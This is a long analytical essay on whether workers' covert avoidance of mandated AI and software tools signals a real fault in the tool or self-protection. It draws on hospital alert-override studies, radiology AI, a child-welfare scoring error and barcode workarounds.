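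In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people who admit to using AI are trusted less. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (University of Arizona, 2025), which describes their work, also reports that people are trusted even less if someone else exposes their AI use. An employee whose company counts prompts, but whose clients or colleagues look down on AI, can satisfy both by doing the work by hand and faking the prompts.

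Other offices reward the appearance of AI use. The marketing writer who pretends to keep a to-do list with Claude also spends an extra twenty minutes checking copy by hand, then says that Claude edited it as well. "Everyone's really happy with my performance," the writer told Aftermath. The safest career choice depends on who is watching and what they value, and neither depends much on how well the tool works.

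### Why motives mix

A self-protective motive doesn't rule out a real fault in the tool. The utility company employee who asks Copilot about the weather to meet a prompt count is plainly protecting a performance review. But the same employee told Aftermath that the few times they tried Copilot for real work, its answers were either too basic to help or "flat out wrong". A manager who discovered the fake prompts and concluded that the employee was only gaming the review would miss the problems with Copilot's answers.

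The reasons workers give don't settle the matter either. A video game artist who doesn't want to use AI told Aftermath that bosses respond better to talk of copyright fines, confidential content and wasted money. A worker at a game translation company called the security of sensitive material "the best tool" for resisting enforced AI use. These people choose their arguments for effect, so their complaints are weaker evidence than they appear. But the risks may be real, so an employer who learns that a complaint was tactical still has to check whether it is true.

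A design fault can also give workers a reason to protect themselves. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management about the AI systems they use. The five in finance worked with systems that approve or deny loans, and had to explain to customers decisions they had not made. Lee and colleagues call this "accountability-authority asymmetry", meaning that the system has the authority to decide but the worker is answerable for the result. A banker who found a way around such a system might be trying only to avoid blame. The employer would still have a design problem, because the person who answers for the decision cannot properly examine or correct it.

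### Telling self-protection from a fault

The pattern of avoidance can help explain why people avoid a tool when their stated motives do not. If the tool is faulty, people should avoid it most in the cases it gets wrong, and people with different jobs and opinions of AI should avoid it in the same cases. If people are protecting themselves, those with the most to lose should avoid it most, whether or not it is accurate in their cases. Avoidance by someone about to retire, or by a department the tool could never replace, is therefore stronger evidence of a fault than avoidance by the staff it is meant to replace.

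Selective avoidance alone does not show that a tool is faulty. The sales staff at the Chinese education company kept their most promising prospects away from the algorithm, although it did about as well as they did. Workers may keep important cases for themselves because those cases bring money or prestige. As with overrides, the employer has to check how the tool would have done in the cases that people kept from it. This check can reveal a fault even if everyone who avoided the tool did so out of fear.

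Employers can also test for self-protection by removing a reason for it. They could promise that nobody will lose a job because of the tool, or stop using its records in performance reviews. If use rises and stays high, self-protection was probably a large part of the explanation. If people still avoid the tool in the same cases, a fault becomes more likely, although they may not believe the promise. Employers could test for a fault by repairing a suspected one while leaving jobs and reviews as they were. If the tool is both threatening and faulty, either change might raise use somewhat, but neither would end non-use on its own.

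## The view that non-use is a warning about the system

Safety researchers tend to focus less on workers' motives than on their working conditions, so when staff depart from a procedure, researchers ask what made it hard to follow. On this view, covert non-use may be the only sign of a fault that managers get, because staff who quietly work around a problem also remove most of the other evidence of it.

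### How private fixes hide faults

The process begins when someone runs into a local failure, such as software that rejects a valid order. Reporting it would take time or make them look difficult, so they find a way around it and tell nobody. The work still gets done to an acceptable standard, and managers, who see only the results, conclude that the system works.

The best evidence for this comes from hospital nursing and mostly concerns supplies and equipment rather than software. In *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) report 239 hours of observation of 26 nurses at nine hospitals, most chosen for their reputation for excellent nursing. They saw 194 failures. Twenty-eight were errors, such as forgetting a patient's medication for a whole shift. The other 166 were problems that kept a nurse from doing a task as planned, such as missing drugs, broken equipment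 or an ordinary meal delivered to a diabetic patient.

For 93% of the problems, the nurses did only what they needed to do to keep caring for the patient. One nurse ran out of clean linen on a night shift and took some from another unit. The patients got clean beds, but the other unit now had less linen, and nobody responsible for the linen learned of the shortage. Tucker and Edmondson counted any attempt to draw attention to a problem as going further, but only 7% of responses qualified. The true figure may be a little higher, since a nurse could have raised a problem later, when no researcher was watching. ISMP's *Turn Short-Term Fixes Into Long-Term Remedies*, which describes an earlier paper by Tucker and colleagues, reports that only one instance led to a change in the system.

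These nurses worked hard. Nine out of ten of those the researchers followed for a full shift stayed late without pay, by 45 minutes on average. But they had little spare time, and 70% of the nurses interviewed believed that their manager expected them to deal with daily disruptions on their own. Asking for help could make them look incompetent. One nurse recalled that colleagues used to suggest changes, but "no one seems to listen and now no one bothers trying". Seven of the nine nurses who were asked also said that fixing a problem privately was satisfying.

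Nurses spent an average of 33 minutes of each eight-hour shift coping with these failures. Tucker and Edmondson argue that the resulting stability is an illusion, because each fix uses time and energy that could have gone into removing the cause. The problem then returns, and exhausted nurses become even less likely to report it. The Harvard Gazette (2002) adds that the most experienced nurses were especially good at such fixes. A fault may therefore be hardest to see where the staff are most capable.

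AI may make reporting even harder. Lee and colleagues interviewed workers about AI in management, and some said that people presumed its output was correct. One missed the contact with managers that the system had largely replaced. A worker who faces both problems has to convince others that the output could be wrong and also find someone to tell.

In *Human error*, the psychologist James Reason (2000) distinguishes active failures, which are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with a patient or system, from latent conditions, which are weaknesses created by the decisions of designers, procedure writers and senior managers. Latent conditions can lie dormant for years until an active failure and a local trigger turn them into an accident. His examples include untrustworthy alarms and unworkable procedures, both of which give people a reason to bypass software.

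In Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, each safeguard is a slice with holes in it, and an accident usually happens only when the holes in many slices line up. A worker who bypasses a poor tool may cover one hole and open another, because working by hand avoids the tool's mistakes but also removes a check in the cases the tool gets right.

Reason also describes reliability as "a dynamic non-event". People keep a system safe by constantly making small adjustments, and since nothing goes wrong, nobody notices the adjustments. A manager who sees no accidents can't easily tell a sound tool from a bad one that careful staff are working around.

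In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or complain (voice). A company that watches its sales can learn from exit. But a public school set up to respond to complaints may learn little when unhappy parents move their children to private schools, and its officials may even welcome having fewer complaints. Covert non-use is a kind of exit that doesn't show up in sales figures, because someone who has stopped relying on a tool still counts as a user. That person also has less reason to complain about the tool.

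Critics of Hirschman pointed out that people can do both. Tucker and Edmondson saw a nurse on a cancer ward do this after an inexperienced intensive-care nurse moved a sleeping child there and wrongly left the child on a specialised bed that intensive care needed back. The ward nurse returned the bed and also rang the intensive-care manager to explain what had happened, so that it would not happen again.

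### An AI that appeared to work

*Making AI Functional with Workarounds* (Lee, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) gives an insider's account of a private fix for an AI system. The first author, Shang Chieh Lee, worked on a university project to let non-technical staff ask Microsoft Copilot questions about a staff development fund. The fund's transaction log was likely to exceed 35,000 rows a year for a single faculty, more than Copilot could take in at once. Lee wrote a program that condensed the data into short reports and gave Copilot those instead. To anyone who didn't know about the program, Copilot appeared to handle the fund's data on its own.

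Lee developed this fix privately, amid office politics. A manager publicly questioned Lee's job title, and a senior leader insisted on central approval and no extra cost. According to the account, the program became shadow IT and obscured Copilot's limitations. It also left staff dependent on the technical help that the project was supposed to make unnecessary.

This is one person's account of their own project, and the manager might tell it differently. Lee was also trying to make the AI usable, not to avoid it. Condensing a large table before giving it to a language model is common practice, so "fault" may be too strong for what the program concealed. Even so, another faculty that adopted the same chatbot without Lee's program would probably have been disappointed.

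AI can now devise some of these fixes itself. *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (2026) describes academic work in which the AI system wrote the procedure for managing its own limitation. That may save the worker some trouble, but it doesn't guarantee that a manager will learn about the limitation.

Robots need similar help. *Patchwork*, a study of waste workers at two American sites, uses the word "patchwork" for the human labour that fills the gap between what AI is supposed to do and what it does. *Pseudo-Automation* (2024) gives the examples of mopping up water left by an automatic floor cleaner and moving a bottle so that a recycling robot can pick it up.

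For *Stories from the Frontline*, Kang and Fox (2022) spent 20 months at an American airport that received four floor-cleaning robots free in return for letting the manufacturer test them there. Managers and engineers emphasised how well the robots worked. The cleaners worried about safety in crowded areas, and one complained at a morning briefing that the robots added ten minutes to the daily routine. The case shows how an account of a machine's performance can leave out the work that makes that performance possible, though it does not involve covert non-use, because the cleaners kept the robots running and complained openly.

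### How much non-use should raise suspicion

Private fixes can hide faults, but people also avoid tools that work well. How far covert non-use should raise suspicion depends on how much more common it is when a tool is faulty. Bayes' rule puts this precisely:

posterior odds of a fault = prior odds of a fault × P(non-use | fault) / P(non-use | no fault)

The prior odds are the odds of a fault before anyone discovered the non-use, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. P(non-use | fault) is the probability of seeing this much non-use if the tool is faulty, and P(non-use | no fault) is the probability if the tool is sound. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. If the ratio is 1, the non-use does not change the odds of a fault.

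Suppose a hospital group has 100 software tools, 10 of which have a serious fault. Staff covertly avoid 6 of the 10 faulty tools (60%) and 18 of the 90 sound ones (20%). If the group discovers that staff are avoiding a particular tool, the chance that it is faulty is 6 in 24, or 25%. The formula gives the same answer, because prior odds of 1 to 9 multiplied by a likelihood ratio of 3 (0.6 / 0.2) give posterior odds of 3 to 9, or 25%.

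Suppose the group then learns that patients' complaints have risen since the tool arrived, and that such a rise is five times as likely with a faulty tool as with a sound one. If the rise is independent of the non-use, the odds of a fault increase from 1:3 to 5:3, a probability of 62.5%. Independence here means that, among faulty tools and among sound tools taken separately, complaints are as likely to rise where staff avoid the tool as where they use it.

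Ordinary use is also evidence. In the example, staff do not avoid 76 of the tools, and 4 of those are faulty, so learning that staff really use a tool lowers the chance that it is faulty from 10% to about 5%. Usage figures inflated by fake prompts don't justify that lower estimate. Heavy use is also weak evidence against faults that users can't see, especially if the tool saves them effort.

Employers seldom know these probabilities, but they can still avoid treating every instance of non-use as a warning. Quiet avoidance is common enough that one person not using the tool for one task is very weak evidence of a fault.

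### What strengthens or weakens the warning

Widespread dislike of a mandate weakens the warning because it leads people to avoid sound tools too. Suppose a new usage quota annoys the staff in the invented example so much that they now avoid 70% of faulty tools and 50% of sound ones. Non-use becomes more common, but the likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 1.4, so discovering non-use raises the chance of a fault from 10% to only about 13%.

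Avoidance is usually more informative when it is concentrated in one type of case. Reason observes that mishaps fall into recurrent patterns because the same circumstances provoke similar errors in different people. If nurses on several wards use a dosing tool for adults but not for children, a general dislike of the mandate is a poor explanation, and the tool's doses for children are the obvious thing to check. Avoidance concentrated in one ward is harder to interpret, because that ward may have unusual patients but may also have had poor training or a manager who hates the software.

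Timing can also help explain non-use. If non-use jumps just after a software update, while quotas and job prospects stay the same, the update probably contributed. It may have introduced an error or only moved a familiar button. If the organisation installs the update at different sites on different dates, it can check whether non-use rises at each site as the update arrives. It can then compare the tool's answers to the same cases before and after the update.

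Expertise matters when it helps people recognise a wrong answer. A pharmacist who avoids a drug-interaction checker is more likely to know that it is wrong than a new clerk who avoids it because the menus are confusing. But experts may have more status to protect, and long experience doesn't guarantee good judgment, as the bail study showed. An expert's avoidance is most informative when the expert has relevant facts that the tool lacks and regularly learns how cases turn out.

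### Why a rumour is not many witnesses

Ten people who avoid a tool may provide ten pieces of evidence that it is faulty, or only one if nine of them are copying the first. Suppose Ana, a nurse, stops using a tool after it gives what looks like a wrong dose, and this raises the chance that the tool is faulty to 25%. Ben hears Ana's story and stops using it too. If Ben would have been just as likely to copy Ana whether or not the tool was faulty, his decision has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the chance stays at 25%. It would still be 25% if eight more nurses copied them in the same way.

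Ben's decision would add evidence of a fault if Ben had tested the tool first. Suppose that, after hearing the story and trying some cases, Ben would give up a faulty tool 80% of the time and a sound one 40% of the time. Ben's decision then has a likelihood ratio of 2, and the chance of a fault rises to 40%. Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that an opinion that depends on someone else's can still add support, though some philosophers hold that it never does. This affects how much weight a rumour deserves. An investigator should therefore ask what each person saw for themselves instead of dismissing everyone who heard the story from a colleague.

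Stories about AI probably spread easily among colleagues. *The Fabricated Front* (2026) found that workers who hide their AI use from managers often discuss it openly with their peers. That study concerns hidden use, but the games studio workers shared a way to avoid AI when they telephoned one another about how to get their old tool back. A manager who later finds the same behaviour in several teams could easily make the mistake of thinking each team arrived at it independently.

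Repetition can also mislead people. In four experiments reported in *Psychological adaptations for assessing gossip veracity*, Hess and Hagen (2006) found that people sensibly believed gossip more when it came from several sources and when those sources were independent. But simple repetition also made gossip more believable to people who found it relatively uninteresting, and a busy manager could easily find a complaint about software uninteresting.

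### Whether this excuses every violation

In Reason's account, a person can be responsible for breaking a rule even when the violation is also a warning about the system. Reason classes procedural violations as active failures and says that the operators at Chernobyl "wrongly violated plant procedures" when they switched off successive safety systems. He also insists that such acts nearly always have a history in the organisation, which an investigator can examine without approving of the act.

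In the invented example, three out of four tools that staff covertly avoid have no serious fault. A 25% chance of a fault isn't enough to conclude that the tool is dangerous or that staff were right to avoid it, but it may justify reviewing the cases they handled without it. Hospitals have found broken alerts in a similar way, by reading doctors' override comments. Whether to discipline someone is a separate question, and in a just culture the answer depends on whether the deviation was reasonable or reckless.

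An organisation needs stronger evidence for some responses than for others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a faulty tool would cause $300,000 of harm, replacing it would cost $100,000, and a check that reliably reveals any fault would cost $30,000. Finding a fault and replacing the tool would save $200,000 before the cost of the check. At the original 10% chance of a fault, the expected saving is $20,000, which is less than the check costs. Once covert non-use has raised the estimated chance to 25%, the expected saving is $50,000 and the check is worthwhile. Replacing the tool without checking would still be a mistake, since it would cost $100,000 to prevent an expected $75,000 of harm. Even at 62.5%, checking first is slightly better, with an expected net gain of $95,000 compared with $87,500 for replacing the tool immediately.

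## Hospitals and child protection: whether people who bypass a tool are right about it

Hospitals are a good place to check whether people who reject a tool's advice are right, because hospital records contain the advice, the clinician's response and often what happened to the patient. Most of this evidence is about open overrides, but it gives some idea of how often doctors who secretly ignore the software are right, since they and the doctors who override alerts may both think the advice is wrong. The comparison is rough. Overriding usually takes only a click or two, so doctors do it even for trivial reasons that they wouldn't bother to hide. Someone who hides non-use may have a serious objection, or may just expect to lose an argument about it.

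Some hospital staff come closer to covert non-use. Doctors type gibberish where they are supposed to enter a reason, and nurses scan a patient's barcode away from the patient. Much of the software they bypass predates today's AI and follows fixed rules, such as warning about any drug on a patient's allergy list.

### How often doctors override alerts, and how often they are right

When a doctor orders a drug by computer, clinical decision support compares the order with the patient's record and may interrupt with a warning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of these warnings. Doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of them. In most of the studies, pharmacists or doctors then checked overrides against patients' charts and published guidelines, and judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate.

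| Type of alert | Share that doctors overrode | Share of overrides that reviewers considered appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |
| Drugs risky for older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |

These ranges are too wide to show whether doctors are generally right to override alerts. In one intensive-care study, reviewers approved 82% of overrides of drug-interaction alerts, and in another they approved none. Doctors on similar wards are unlikely to differ that much, so the alerts or the reviewers' standards probably did. The range for kidney alerts should be even wider, since Poly and colleagues also list a study in which reviewers approved only 12%. But all five studies that looked for harm found that inappropriate overrides led to more adverse drug effects.

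*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) reports that doctors at two hospitals in Riyadh overrode 95.2% of 4.4 million alerts between June 2015 and December 2017.

The software required doctors to give a reason each time they overrode an alert. For 37.7% of overrides, they chose the menu option "no overridden reason selected". For another 43.4%, they chose "physician approved override", which is hardly more informative. Few typed anything, and 68% of the typed entries were meaningless, such as "S", "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". Filling in the field this way resembles faked use, because a manager who counted completed fields might have thought the doctors were weighing each alert.

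Two clinical pharmacists examined 307 of the overrides and found 79% appropriate. Their sample contained similar numbers of most types of alert, but four in five of the hospitals' alerts were warnings about duplicate drugs. Weighting the results by how often doctors overrode each type raises the figure to roughly 87%.

An appropriate override also doesn't mean that the alert malfunctioned. The pharmacists found that 80% of the alerts had appeared when their rules required. The egg-allergy rule worked as intended for all 40 of its alerts in the sample, but it was still nearly useless because doctors were right to override 38 of them.

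The number of alerts helps explain the gibberish. For every 100 drugs that doctors ordered for inpatients, the software produced more than 320 alerts. One prescription for nine milligrams of warfarin, a blood thinner, could set off several duplicate-drug warnings if the doctor made up the dose from tablets of different strengths.

People who see too many needless alerts stop paying attention to them. This alert fatigue is most dangerous when a rare alert matters. Drug-allergy alerts made up only 0.3% of the Riyadh total, and doctors overrode 91% of them. In the pharmacists' sample, 23 of 37 overrides of these alerts were appropriate, compared with only 16 of 37 for a separate alert about new drug allergies. The samples are small, but they suggest that doctors who rightly ignored most alerts also ignored many that could have prevented a severe reaction.

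### Alerts that doctors accept but don't act on

Counting overrides can also miss non-use. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied an alert that urged primary care doctors to treat high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. The alert appeared as soon as the doctor opened the patient's chart, and the doctor had to respond before continuing. Of the 1,243 times it appeared, doctors overrode it 59.6% of the time. Another 14.6% of the time they clicked "remind me next visit", which dismissed the alert without a justification, and some did this at visit after visit. Samal and colleagues suggest that this may have been a workaround, although the doctors may just have been short of time.

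Doctors who accepted the alert often didn't sign the orders it recommended. Accepting it put the orders in a queue for signature, but doctors signed only about a third of the blood tests and between 12% and 39% of the drug orders, depending on the drug and whether it was new to the patient. They signed none of the requests for a kidney specialist's opinion. A manager who counted acceptances would have greatly overestimated how often doctors did what the alert recommended.

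A manager who counted signatures would have made the opposite mistake. Doctors who saw the alert placed orders that matched its advice, by any route, for 49.9% of patients, compared with 34.6% for doctors who did not see it. Their patients' blood pressure also improved more. Many doctors who dismissed the alert were therefore probably objecting to its timing, not its advice. One wrote, "PLEASE ELIMINATE A BPA [alert] THAT STOPS ME FROM STARTING A VISIT". Forcing doctors to respond may also have caused mistakes. In four cases, a doctor appears to have ordered a drug by accident, and the patient pointed it out.

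### What angry comments revealed

A student researcher reviewing alert overrides at Partners HealthCare, a Boston hospital network, noticed some of the comments doctors had typed. They had answered a reminder to prescribe a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, with "you are stupid" and "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" Carvedilol is a beta blocker, but the hospital's drug list put it in a separate class that the alert's rule did not cover. The network kept such comments for audits and did not usually use them to find faults.

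Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Cranky comments*, investigated how many other faults the comments could reveal. Between May 2015 and March 2017, 282 rules produced at least one alert, and 120 of them drew ten or more comments. For each of the 120, a reviewer read up to 50 comments and compared them with patients' charts and the rule's stated logic. The reviewer called a rule broken if it had produced at least one alert that its own logic did not allow, and improvable if it had only overlooked an important fact in a patient's chart. A second reviewer checked the verdicts. The two reviewers found 62 broken rules, 13 improvable ones and 45 with neither problem.

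One broken rule warned of low potassium in patients taking digoxin, another heart drug. It misfired when the laboratory entered a word such as "hemolyzed" instead of a number. After the hospital corrected the rule, its alerts fell from 977 a week to 474. An improvable rule reminded doctors to measure blood levels of cyclosporine even in patients who used it only as eye drops.

The study's best-known figure is that comments uncovered malfunctions in 26% of active rules. That figure includes both broken and improvable rules, 75 of 282 in all. Broken rules alone make up 22% of the total. Both percentages are minimums, because nobody examined the 162 rules with fewer than ten comments. But a rule counted as broken if it misfired even once, so the study doesn't show that a quarter of all alerts were wrong.

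The 120 rules had drawn more than 36,000 comments, too many for some hospitals to read. Aaron and colleagues therefore tested three ways of ranking the rules so that investigators could start with those most likely to be faulty. The first used the share of a rule's alerts that drew any comment. The second used the share of its comments that contained words or punctuation suggesting frustration. For the third, the reviewer labelled ten comments per rule as worth investigating or not, and a naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical program, learned from those labels which words to look for in the remaining comments.

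| Basis of the ranking | Malfunctioning rules among the top 20 | Chance that a malfunctioning rule ranks above a sound one |
|---|---|---|
| Share of alerts with a comment | 8 | 49% |
| Frustrated words and punctuation | 16 | 72% |
| Trained classifier | 17 | 74% |
| Random order | About 12 | 50% |

Ranking rules by how often people commented on them was no better than chance at finding malfunctions overall, and worse than chance among the top 20. Doctors may comment often on an alert that works correctly to explain an exception. Ranking rules by frustrated language in the comments was much more useful. The top 20 included 16 of the 75 malfunctioning rules and 4 of the 45 working ones, a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. The classifier did slightly better but took far more work, and the hospital decided to have staff read every comment daily, with the frustrated ones highlighted.

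This approach depends on people writing down what annoyed them. The Riyadh doctors who typed "CCCC" may have been just as annoyed, but their entries gave an investigator nothing to follow up. Someone who avoids the software altogether leaves no entry at all.

### Looking for bad alerts without comments

*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that works even when staff close an alert without comment. The researchers counted every interrupting alert on which staff at the Mayo Clinic's hospitals took no action in the first half of 2023, leaving out drug-interaction and drug-allergy warnings. They looked for alerts with the highest totals and for sudden changes over time, then broke the totals down by hospital, department and job. A panel of more than 30 experts discussed the results,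 and smaller groups of technical and clinical staff investigated any alert the panel could not explain.

Eleven of about 1,500 alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Staff took no action on 99% of reminders to verify the medicines a patient had been taking at home, which appeared when a doctor opened the medicine list before the pharmacist had finished it. They also took no action on 98% of alerts about suicidal thoughts. A listed diagnosis such as depression could trigger this alert whatever the reason for admission, and nurses could not act on it directly. Both subjects were important, but the alerts came at the wrong moment or for the wrong patient.

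In April 2023, overrides of an alert about isolating infectious patients rose sharply, mostly at one site, although nobody had changed the alert's software. The technical group found no error in its logic. The Mayo Clinic had ended universal masking for COVID-19 at around that time, so the alert probably no longer matched what staff were doing. An employer that looks only for software faults could miss this kind of problem.

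The method is more useful for finding alerts to investigate than for measuring how often users are right. Al Wahsh and colleagues define a malfunction as any undesired output, and they describe the most overridden alerts as malfunctioning partly because people override them. Under that definition, users who override alerts are nearly always right. The panel also traced four of the eight alerts with steadily high totals to regulatory requirements. Staff may find these alerts tiresome even when the alerts do what the regulations require.

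### Radiologists and AI

It is harder to judge whether people who bypass a tool are right when the tool is image-reading AI than when it is a rule about potassium, because a radiologist and the software can look at the same scan and honestly disagree. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studies an AI system that searches for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot blocking an artery in the lungs. An academic health system introduced it at eight sites between 2019 and 2022. When the AI detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows an orange alert with a picture of the suspicious area. The radiologist still makes the diagnosis and is free to disagree with the AI.

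Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive flags in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the average levelled off. They may have learned from experience that the flags were usually right, begun to defer to the AI too readily, or come to fear blame for missing a clot that it had flagged. Some radiologists remained sceptical, or became so again. The 95th percentile of rejection rates fell from about 65% to 30% by the second year but was back at 50% by the fifth, while the median fell from about 20% to zero.

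Later scans are a poor test of whether the radiologist or the AI read the first scan correctly. Some patients had another scan within 30 days of a radiologist rejecting the AI's flag. In 65.4% of these cases, the radiologist and the AI agreed that the second scan showed no clot, and in 30.8% they agreed that it showed one. Taken alone, these figures would suggest that the radiologists had been right about twice as often as they had been wrong. But judging by the percentages, the group probably included only about 26 patients, and doctors don't choose patients for a second scan at random. Clots can also form or dissolve within a month. Even when the radiologist and the AI had both seen a clot on the first scan, they agreed on one again in only 36.1% of second scans.

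Death rates don't show whether people were right to bypass the AI either. Thirty-day mortality rose from 4.3% to 5.1% after the AI was introduced, but the later period included the COVID-19 pandemic. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues have not yet estimated the AI's own effect on patients' health.

The study also offers rare evidence of silent non-use. The software recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over the AI's picture before signing a report. The quarter who did this least (for about 8% of flags) and the quarter who did it most (for about 45%) both rejected 19% of flags on average. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the first group was passively bypassing the AI and the second was actively vetting it. If so, an employer that looked only at rejection rates could not tell radiologists who studied the AI's evidence from those who ignored it.

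Agreement with an AI tool is also a poor measure of whether people use it. Radiologists who seldom looked at the AI's picture still agreed with 81% of its flags, presumably because they had seen the same clots themselves.

Radiologists at a Brisbane hospital had more specific complaints about an AI tool that marks possible abnormalities on chest scans. Naicker, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology*, conducted 43 interviews before, during and after the tool's introduction. Staff described false findings, slow output and too many extra images. One consultant said, "I usually ignore it", and another reported that the tool had circled "fecal matter in the splenic flexure", a bend in the colon.

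Clinicians tended to bypass the tool when it was slow or inaccurate, so at first their non-use reflected its faults. But the early distrust remained after the tool had partly improved, so the fault that made people stop using a tool may not be why they still avoid it. Other clinicians came to use it as a second check after reading the scan themselves. Naicker and colleagues did not measure the tool's accuracy, so their interviews can't show how much of the remaining distrust was justified. The interviews do suggest one reason such problems go unreported, which is that before the launch a consultant knew of no way to send feedback about new software.

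*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) reports a survey of 65 radiologists who read scans remotely with an AI tool that looks for bleeding in the brain. Only 18.5% thought its false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable. Half trusted the AI when its result matched their own reading, but only two of the 65 trusted it when it didn't. Radiologists who distrust the tool whenever it differs from them will seldom let it correct them, although about a third of respondents said it made them less likely to overlook a subtle bleed on a busy shift.

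Twelve of the 23 specialists in brain imaging thought the time they spent on false alarms outweighed the tool's benefits, compared with 10 of the 42 other radiologists. The specialists may be better at recognising false alarms, or they may need less help. The survey did not test the AI. Because bleeding is rare, the radiologists could be right about the burden of false alarms even if the AI has no error to repair. About a third also felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the AI, which could tempt some of them to keep disagreements out of the record.

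### Child-welfare workers who saw the wrong score

A software error at a child-welfare agency created an unusually clear test of whether people can correct a tool. Call workers there decide which reports about children to "screen in", meaning that a social worker will visit the family. Software gives them a risk score for each call, but some scores were wrong because the software had miscalculated information about families' earlier contact with child welfare. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues, compared the scores workers saw with the ones they should have seen.

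The workers were more likely to screen in a call when an error made its displayed score too low. If they had relied on the score alone, the error would have carried into their decisions. They didn't have to know about the error to avoid this. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* explains in a summary of the research that they could look up the correct history in the agency's records and also drew on their experience.

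The results of the social workers' visits support these decisions. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the screened-in calls that had a displayed score of 11 to 15 when the score should have been higher. Across all investigated calls, the share that led to a new case rose from 18% before the agency introduced the software to 21% afterwards, and the share that social workers connected to an existing case rose from 19% to 23%. Other changes at the agency could explain these increases, and opening a case doesn't prove that a child was in danger. The figures also leave out the calls that workers screened out, where a mistake would be hardest to discover.

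The call workers disagreed with the software openly, and the agency allowed this. Unlike most of the bail judges, they had a clear advantage over the software because they could see facts that it had garbled.

### Barcodes that nurses scan away from the patient

Nurses' barcode workarounds are the closest hospital example of covert non-use. Before giving a drug, a nurse is supposed to scan the barcodes on the package and the patient's wristband so that the computer can check the patient, drug, dose, route and time. Koppel and colleagues (2008) documented 15 types of workaround, according to *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration*, the protocol for a later study. Some nurses attached patients' barcodes to computer carts. Others scanned the drugs for several patients in advance and carried them together.

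If a nurse scans a barcode on a cart instead of the one on the patient's wrist, the event log (the computer's time-stamped record of who did what) may still show perfect compliance, because the two scans can look the same. But the nurse has not checked who is in the bed, so the computer will confirm that the drug is going to the right patient even when it is not.

Koppel and colleagues traced these workarounds to 31 causes, so laziness is a poor general explanation. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies* (2025), a review of qualitative studies, lists missing or unusable barcodes on drugs and wristbands, inflexible or badly maintained systems, and interruptions on the ward. The nurses were often right that something was wrong, but these faults don't make it less important to check a patient's identity.

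Nurses make a similar trade-off at automated dispensing cabinets, which store drugs on the ward. An override lets them take a drug before a pharmacist has verified the order. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use* (2025), a review of research on these cabinets, reports that nurses often use the override when the need is not urgent. It lists queues at the cabinet and confusion about the rules as possible causes. Queues are a problem, but skipping the pharmacist's check is an unsafe way to avoid them. The hospital could buy another cabinet instead.

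Workarounds of this kind are hard to count from computer records. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* is based on disguised observation of nurses at four Dutch hospitals between 2014 and 2016.

### When rejection has pointed to a real fault

Staff have been most reliable when they could see for themselves what the tool had got wrong. A doctor with a normal potassium result on the screen needs little judgment to reject a warning that the result is missing. Staff have been less reliable about dangers that rarely occur, such as allergic reactions, because experience seldom corrects their mistakes. The same person can therefore judge one type of alert well and another badly, and an overall rejection rate combines the two.

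A nurse who secretly avoids a dosing tool can see the same patient chart as one who overrides it openly, and may be just as right about an error in the patient's weight. But because the avoidance was secret, the employer has to reconstruct the disputed cases and ask what information the nurse had that the software lacked. A specific fact in the chart is good reason to suspect a fault, but a general claim that the warnings never turn out to matter is much weaker evidence.

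## Shadow IT: whether people reject the tool or the mandate

What people use instead of a required tool is a clue to what they object to. An employee who drops the company chatbot and uses a different one for the same task has rejected that chatbot, not AI. The software technician who added up client figures in Excel rejected AI for that task, though perhaps only because a spreadsheet is better at sums. Someone who goes back to doing the job by hand may dislike AI, may dislike only this tool, or may know of no better one that the employer allows.

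People may choose an unapproved tool for reasons other than quality, so their choice doesn't always show that the mandated tool is worse. A personal chatbot account doesn't appear on the employer's dashboard, so a worker who resents being monitored may prefer it even if the company's chatbot is just as good. Other people object to the supplier. Some NHS staff refuse to use software made by Palantir, an American data company, although some American soldiers asked for it in place of their Army's own system.

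An employer can separate objections to the tool from objections to the mandate by changing one thing at a time. If it drops a usage quota and people then use the tool voluntarily, they were probably objecting to the quota. If it keeps the quota but allows a second tool, and people switch, they disliked something about the first tool. The first tool isn't necessarily unsafe, since the second may only be faster or more pleasant to use. To find out whether the first is less safe, the employer has to test both tools on the same cases and compare their errors.

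### Why people use unapproved software

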